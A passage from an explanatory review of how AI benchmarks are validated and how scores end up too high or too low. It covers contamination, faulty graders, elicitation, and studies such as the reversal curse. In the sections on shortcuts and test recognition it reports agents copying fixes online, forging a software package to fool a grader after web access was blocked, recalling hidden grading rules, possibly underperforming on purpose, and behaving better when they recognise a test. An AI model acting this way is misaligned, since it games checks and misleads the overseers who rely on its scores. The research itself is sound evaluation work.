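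A defender of the inferential account can say that most of this trouble comes from abstract terms such as "reasoning" or "theory of mind". A company that wants a model to write database queries can define the job, sample real queries and check the results, without a theory of cognition. Freiesleben's third premise applies to the abstract terms and has little to do with cases like that. He also accepts that the network account would need help from the inferential one if attention turned to the legal and ethical implications of scores, which it already has. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) quotes Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged by tools that include benchmarks. Even if a network can define such a capability, someone still has to argue that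 a given score justifies a legal duty.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the items represent everything the test is supposed to cover. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers, which language models struggle with. The share of questions on each subject also matters. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts nearly six times as much as chemistry in a simple average.

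Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same attribute. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should usually be above average on the other. Sühr and colleagues warn that if older "intelligence" benchmarks never measured intelligence, a new benchmark's agreement with them is evidence that it doesn't measure intelligence either.

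Discriminant evidence shows that a test agrees less with tests of other capabilities than with tests of the same one. Kearns argues that if MATH scores tracked scores on a geography quiz as closely as they tracked FrontierMath scores, there would be no reason to speak of mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. A test's format can also make scores depend on skills the test isn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require structured output, such as a particular data format. Producing this output is hard in itself for some models, so a model may reason correctly but lose the mark because it misplaced a bracket.

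Predictive evidence shows that scores predict something people care about outside the test. Freiesleben gives the example of using reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, which makes sense only if models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on the forms. Sühr and colleagues cite a study in which Jung and colleagues gave models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The models' rankings on these tests did not match how they behaved in practical tasks.

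### What benchmark developers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often developers provide such evidence. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts then answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's conclusions.

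About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Counting the papers that gave no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks had an unclear or disputed target. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses mathematical ability to show why this matters. A software engineer may care whether a model gets the right answers in one application, while a cognitive scientist may care whether it works the way people do. Nobody can say whether the test succeeds until its developer picks one meaning.

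Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from readily available datasets. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A gap between two models that might be due to chance can't support any claim about their capabilities, although omitting these checks isn't itself a failure of construct validity.

More encouragingly, 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, though even a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 35% compared their benchmark with others of its kind, which is the first step towards convergent evidence. All these percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

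### Testing the names against the scores

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as "reasoning" or "bias". They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48, they measured how similar the two rankings of the models were. If the labels are accurate, benchmarks with the same label should produce closely matching rankings, more so than benchmarks with different labels.

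Capability benchmarks showed convergent validity but mostly lacked discriminant validity. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with each other, but they often correlated just as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks. Only summarization benchmarks were distinct from benchmarks for other capabilities.

In a second analysis, the researchers predicted individual held-out answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted a one-parameter item response model twice, once with a single ability for each AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning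 from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating reasoning benchmarks from each other.

Safety benchmarks agreed less with one another. Two labelled "refusal", or two labelled "bias", often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite ways. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks were badly built, since bias may be several properties that don't correlate. Benchmarks for ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks that shared their label.

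The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal, where a model loses marks for turning down harmless requests. Modelling them as separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 for these pairs. But models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as would be expected if both measured a single tendency, caution, that raises one score and lowers the other. A theory in which more ability always helps can't represent such a tendency, so the higher AUC doesn't show that there are two attributes.

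Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format also predicted agreement, about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a language model and all others, a shared label no longer predicted agreement. The average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

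These results depend on labels that the researchers assigned, some of which are broad. The analysis also did not remove the general advantage that some models have on almost every test. If a strong common influence raises all scores, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will look alike even if they measure different things.

Kearns tried to account for that influence by including model size in the statistical analysis. The data were 4,395 open models' scores on 19 groups of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, with tasks ranging from counting objects to spotting sarcasm. Kearns first applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among scores. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. Models' scores on this factor also rose with their number of parameters, so Kearns took it to be largely a proxy for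 size.

Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI system's size influences its hidden capabilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The largest was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the next on sarcasm and common-sense judgements, and the smallest on keeping track of several steps.

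This result seems to come mostly from the S-shaped curve, although Kearns credits the treatment of size. In another of the thesis's comparisons, a version with the curve but no information about size produced almost the same factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors still rose with size.

The evidence from prediction is also weak. Kearns hid one group of puzzles at a time and used the factors to predict the highest fifth of its scores. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to a model's size and training. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one group of puzzles. Kearns also notes that the analysis can't support causal conclusions and that every item was multiple choice. The study is useful for showing how to test for distinct capabilities,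 but it is weak evidence that these three exist.

### Should models take human tests?

Sühr and colleagues think it is a mistake to replace poorly validated AI benchmarks with tests that psychologists have spent decades refining for humans. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Psychologists choose and calibrate test items on a particular group of people, and the meaning of a score depends on that calibration.

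They describe the relation between a trait and the answer to one item with a simple equation:

item score = baseline + loading × trait + error

An item's loading is how strongly answers to it reflect the trait being measured. A test has measurement invariance if people and models with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of item scores. Without it, a person and a model with equal scores may have different levels of the trait.

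A model can appear human on a personality questionnaire by accident. Suppose answers run from 1 to 5 and half the items are reversed, meaning that agreement lowers the score, as "I am quiet" does for extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits, so the model would look typical without having any personality. Sühr and colleagues say that some chatbots do repeat an answer this way.

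The argument is less damaging to tests of skill. A model that solves the equations in a school exam has solved them, even if the exam was written for people. But its score doesn't support the further conclusions that people usually draw from a human's score. Passing the bar exam is some evidence that a law graduate can be trusted with a case, because in people the knowledge tends to come with other abilities that the exam doesn't test. A model may pass without those abilities. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented.

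Freiesleben agrees that researchers can't simply give models the standard intelligence tests, if only because the training data may contain the questions. He wants to borrow the theory behind the tests. He argues that readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the developer intends, so the technical meaning should start close to that sense. The network for models, he thinks, may eventually differ from the human one.

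Kearns calls this kind of "top-down" approach misguided, because people don't have scaling laws and models do. Kearns also describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to explain the scores of 591 models with abilities taken from CHC. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, and ended up with one general factor and a mixture of literacy and specialist knowledge. This is some evidence against CHC as a theory of models, but it isn't decisive, because Ilić and Gignac had to sort existing benchmark tasks into abilities by their descriptions. Freiesleben would first build and validate a test for each task. Human psychology is not always a reliable starting point either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown, because few researchers have tested them as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

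The two sides are closer than the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper suggests. Sühr and colleagues also recommend nomological networks, and they accept that a claim about "machine intelligence" has to make sense within the networks established for humans. They would prefer researchers to find how models actually differ and define new constructs for those differences. That seems the better route for anyone willing to give up the familiar words. A developer who keeps the word "reasoning" invites the expectations that come with it, and so should test them. But the familiar words are hard to avoid. Kearns's statistical analysis produced factors without names, and Kearns still described the puzzles behind one of them as needing "semantic intuition".

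## What makes a test result too high or too low?

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 independent programming items. Even if the items measure programming skill, the model's success rate on other items like them may be higher or lower than 80%. Luck is one reason, and the usual error bar accounts for it. The error bar doesn't account for leaked test questions, a broken grader or a badly equipped agent, any of which can shift a score by much more than luck does.

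### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a very large pool of similar items. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 80% of 500 test items correctly, the standard error of its score is about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Sampling error can make the score too high or too low, and halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

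A comparison between two models is more precise if both answer the same items. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 76%. If they answered different samples of 500 items, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points, and a 4-point gap could easily be luck. If they answered the same 500, an unusually easy batch would have raised both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. If A alone solved 50 of those items, B alone solved 30, and they had the same result on the rest, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points in A's favour.

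Chance also affects a result because a model may solve a question on one run and miss it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to which questions are in the test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level if the tester ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. More runs can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but Wang found that this was usually the smaller part in paired comparisons.

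Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get rid of the randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise. For example, if a model's chances of getting various true-or-false items right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero turns each item into a certain success or a certain failure, which triples the variance between items.

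All these calculations need adjusting when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it, so a second question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new one. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which means the 9,622 questions gave roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

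### Contamination

Contamination means that test items were in a model's training data. It raises scores because the model can recall answers instead of working them out.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how many copies of a test in the training data it takes to raise a model's score. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as with none, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

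These models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't solve such problems, so they could only gain by memorising. The contamination was also heavy, with 100 copies making up about 2% of the biggest model's training text. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a more capable model with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on data that included three copies of each, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data.

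Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they can sometimes get the model to recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models continued with the next questions in the test and their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems together with their official solutions, and copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

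The researchers then recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is probably too harsh, since it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 80% of the items leaked and ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%. Yet these figures imply that it solved about 86% of the items it hadn't recited, compared with 92% of those it had. The 86% may be too high, because a model may have memorised items that it never recites.

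Altering familiar test items is another way to detect memorisation. In the same study, two coding agents scored 13 and 16 points lower on 89 programming tasks after changes to the requirements or the starting code. Such a drop may come from memorisation, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

A faulty grader can make a score too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, and hidden software tests determine whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned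 that name.

The flawed problems made up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so even an excellent programmer would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, it was more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

Contamination can hide faults in a task, such as tests that require details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, among them a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. A better programmer who hadn't seen the notes would probably have failed the task.

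OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, including some whose tests let incomplete solutions pass. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. They gave each rewritten instruction to an engineer who hadn't seen the original solution, and kept it only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. The best agent solved 99.4% of the tasks in the cleaned set.

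Two simple checks catch many grading faults. A grader should give full marks to the reference answers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for marking mathematics gave them only about 70%. A grader should also give no marks for doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that took no action passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. Dan and colleagues ran both checks on every task they kept. Neither check shows whether a grader handles unusual or partly correct answers well.

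Code that passes a sound test may still fall short of what the software's maintainers require. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with maintainers' reviews and concluded that a naive reading of the scores could overstate how useful agents are.

### Wording and the choice of judge

Jo and Wilson's experiments showed that rewording can move a score either way. Using a language model as the judge adds a similar error. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), switching judge models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points on a classification task, although accuracy rarely changed much. A tester who checked only accuracy could miss a large difference in which mistakes the judges made.

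Raw agreement between judges can also mislead. Two judges who each pass a random 90% of answers will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, but Caban found no such correction in 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share in the whole literature may differ.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how results varied with the phrasing of prompts and the choice of judge. In the safety and political ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the confidence intervals should have been two to three times as wide. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies each factor, followed by a main study that concentrates its budget on whichever factor adds the most error.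 On MMLU, this roughly halved the error for the same budget, although a pilot can measure only the factors that the tester thought to vary.

### Shortcuts

An agent may also pass a test without using the skill the test is meant to measure. Programming benchmarks built from real bugs are especially vulnerable to this, because the fixes are often online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding software company Cursor, Jain reports that one Claude model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro.

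That figure doesn't show how much the lookups raised the score, since the model might have solved many of those tasks unaided. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set out what an auditor has to establish. The test must have made a shortcut available, the agent must have used it, and the grader must have given credit for the result. The inflation is then:

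gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

In one task that Shao and colleagues examined, an agent had to design an efficient sorting procedure. It submitted a published design already known to be optimal and got full marks, with no sign that it had searched for a solution. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 where they could make the comparison. These gaps apply to particular shortcuts, so they don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

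Dan and colleagues compare a leading model's results with and without access to GitHub on a larger set of 731 tasks. The model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of these when GitHub was blocked. Copying therefore accounted for at most 114 successes, or about 16 percentage points of the model's score. The true effect may be smaller, because some failures on the second run could be due to bad luck or the loss of documentation that a programmer would normally consult.

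After internet access was blocked, some agents that could no longer download a fix forged the software package that should have contained it. This could fool the original grader because the grader ran in the agent's own workspace. Dan and colleagues now apply the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the project and grade that. Their protocol also cuts off all internet access except the connection to the model, though a model can still reproduce a fix from its training data.

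### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation makes a score too low. The easiest part of elicitation to measure is the effect of the token budget, which limits how much text an agent can process before the test ends. When the AI Security Institute tested models with increasingly large budgets, they solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On software engineering tasks, success rose by about 25% as the budget went from 1 million to 10 million.

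A fixed token budget affects results on long tasks most. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test on one of the institute's simulated networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model in the report succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a smaller budget could have wrongly concluded that the attack was beyond every model.

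*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple way to measure how extra computation affects test results. The researchers used one scaffold throughout, raised the token budget, compressed the record of earlier work so that agents could continue, and let them resubmit answers. Extra computation helped little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the scaffold may have been unsuitable, or the automated judge may have been unable to detect further improvement. The researchers treat their results as a conservative lower bound.

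If success is still rising at the largest token budget, the score is too low. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help with that scaffold, but a better scaffold might. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and still treated its results as lower bounds. It also cites an audit of 4,766 papers, in which the typical study's test conditions were well behind the best available at the time. Readers who judge current AI by such papers will tend to underestimate it.

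An agent can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested, such as a website blocking automated visitors. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in to remove such obstacles when the aim is to find the upper limit of what an agent can do. The paper argues that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. A single success with this kind of help can show that the agent is able to do a task, but not that it would do so reliably.

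### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a chemical sample, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. In the missing-parameter case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured a narrow form of test recognition on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a computer's command line and hidden tests grade the result. An automated judge looked for cases where an agent stated a grading rule it had neither been given nor found while working. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did it on 1. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the newer model included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and the older one on 6. For a task about harmonising a melody, the newer model listed the exact vocal ranges that the grader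 would check. These counts depend on the judge's accuracy. They also cover only one test, and a model could know that test's rules without being able to tell tests from real use in general.

*When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that behavioural tests are easier to trust for capabilities than for propensities. In a capability test, it can be harmless for the model to recognise the test, or even helpful if this prompts its best effort. But if the model recalls the test's hidden rules, its score will be too high. A model might also underperform deliberately, which would make its score too low.

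Test recognition is a more direct problem for measuring propensities, because the tester wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the test runs, the tester will observe a rate of 2.8%, but the rate in real use will be 10%. More realistic tests would narrow the difference. Counting only the runs in which the agent doesn't mention being tested is less reliable, because the agent may recognise a test without saying so.

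### Releasing results for each item

Comparing two models item by item, accounting for related questions and finding suspicious items all require the result on every item, but developers usually publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should also publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and the response's score. To show this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

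Such data can reveal items that strong models miss and weak models get right, a pattern that often points to an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. The researchers also examined a test of basic deduction. One question, for example, says that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, the groups matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep", for instance, fell into one group. Some models may therefore have been favouring particular animals instead of deducing the answer, which a total score could not have shown.

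Publication takes work, mostly converting and checking the files, but the responses already exist, so nobody has to run the models again. The bigger problem is contamination, because published questions and answers can end up in training data. According to the paper, developers can filter out items they know about, and publishers can restrict access to approved researchers or delay release. But filtering only works if developers are willing to do it, and ERNIE's recitations show that public test sets do get into training data.

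A publisher could reduce this risk by releasing only a code number and a score for each item. Readers could then make paired comparisons and flag suspicious items. They could also calculate correct error bars if the codes showed which items were related. But they would need to see the items themselves to explain what was wrong with them. OpenAI's reviewers could identify the unstated function name in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read both the instructions and the hidden tests.

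## How can tests show why a model succeeds or fails?

A model can get a question wrong for several reasons, even when the question is sound and the grader is fair. Suppose a model adds short numbers correctly but often fails on 20-digit ones. It may not know how to carry, or it may carry properly but lose its place in a long sum. The two explanations predict different results on other sums. If carrying is the problem, the model should also fail on short sums with carries and succeed on long sums without them. If length is the problem, it should do the opposite. So the tester varies the number of carries while holding the length fixed, then varies the length with the carries fixed. Work in the exploratory paradigm mostly uses this method.

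This experiment would show which inputs matter, and behavioural tests alone can establish that. They can often also show which ability is missing, because the tester can supply what the model may lack and see whether the failures stop, as with the biology questions that included the relevant fact. Profiles of abilities and demands extend this idea to many abilities at once. Behavioural tests give much weaker evidence about how the model turns the numbers into an answer internally, because different processes can give the same answers.

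### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models generalise the same way. They invented facts about fictional people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", so that no model could have seen them before. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases, then asked it about the facts in both orders.

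| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The controls rule out several other explanations. The model had learned many of the facts, since it could answer questions in the original order. Models can also make the inference, since they easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Given a description, the model rated the correct name no more likely than a random name from the training set, so it wasn't narrowly missing the right answer. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders made no difference.

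Another experiment tested GPT-4 on real people. It correctly named the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When it was given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

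Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 might also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without that kind of further training showed a similar gap, which makes the privacy explanation less likely. But separating the effect of word order in the training text from the effect of the parents' obscurity requires the experiment with invented facts, where the researchers controlled the order.

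Later work looked for the cause in how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next word. The two models differ in other ways, so the stronger evidence is that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, avoided the curse with a different model design. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) avoided it in ordinary next-word models by changing only the training data. The curse therefore occurs with a common way of training on facts and is not a fixed limit of language models.

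A model may pass the reversal test without storing each fact as a single entry that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models that had learned to reverse facts through training in which they reconstructed hidden words. This worked only when the training made the models predict the entity that the reversed question would ask for. They then measured the models' internal activity and found little sign of single entries. The evidence was more consistent with two separate entries for each fact, one for each direction. A tester who saw only the answers could easily have concluded that the models understood "A is B" and "B is A" to be the same fact.

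Newer models still can't always retrieve what they have learned. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in a test that included reversed questions. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. These figures cover recall in general rather than the reversal gap itself, but they suggest that when such a model misses a reversed question, it has often stored the fact but has trouble retrieving it.

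### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. The study used four puzzles to vary the difficulty of a problem without changing its kind. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. A program checked every move and recorded where each solution first went wrong.

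One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always solved the puzzle with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also wrote out less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

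The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. Shin (2025) later described it as satire, but readers can still check its objections. One correct objection was that the models scored zero for failing to solve impossible versions of the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. No solution exists with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version of their paper, and added that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

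Lawsen also objected that long solutions might not fit within the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen suggested that the models stopped early to avoid a tedious answer, and quoted one that had written that it was doing so. If so, their lists of moves should be correct but unfinished. In the revised paper, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, which suggests that many of the lists contained errors well before their length became a problem.

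Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. There were too few trials for a precise result. The request also changed two things at once, by shortening the answer and by replacing a long series of moves with a well-known textbook program. The results are good evidence that the models knew the method, but little evidence of whether they could carry it out.

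Shojaee and colleagues had a better way to test whether the models lacked the method, which was to put the algorithm in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same point, and the same was true of a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers. Supplying the algorithm should have helped if the models had failed because they couldn't find it, so the difficulty was probably in following it. Shojaee and colleagues count this as a limitation of reasoning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call it a failure of execution and say that people shouldn't mistake it for an inability to reason. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "reasoning" means, which puzzle results can't settle.

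#### Shorter answers and smaller steps

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers are long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but this didn't delay the collapse in performance. Long answers were therefore not the main cause of failure in these models.

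On solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves lead to a solution. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle.

#### Does a sudden collapse mean that reasoning has failed?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They hypothesized that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were following an algorithm, and suddenly if they were relying on pattern matching. They again found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 percentage points.

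That prediction doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses, because small slips can also produce a sudden drop. Suppose a model follows the right algorithm and gets each move right 99.7% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.997 raised to the number of moves, which is 68% with seven disks, 46% with eight, 22% with nine and 5% with ten. Utsho and colleagues give the same kind of formula.

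However, a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results well. If the first error typically comes around move 40, the model makes roughly one error every 40 moves and should solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Something about the larger puzzles seems to have made each move less reliable.

Sinha and colleagues investigated why reliability falls during a long task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best of them got fewer than half of the running totals right when answering without written working. The researchers considered two explanations. Long conversations might make models less accurate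 regardless of content, or models might make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. To distinguish between these, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and adding errors to the history lowered it further. The planted errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Earlier mistakes alone can't explain the Hanoi results, because they can't explain the first mistake.

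Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, build up until they tip it into a wrong token. In the simplest useful version of their formula,

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

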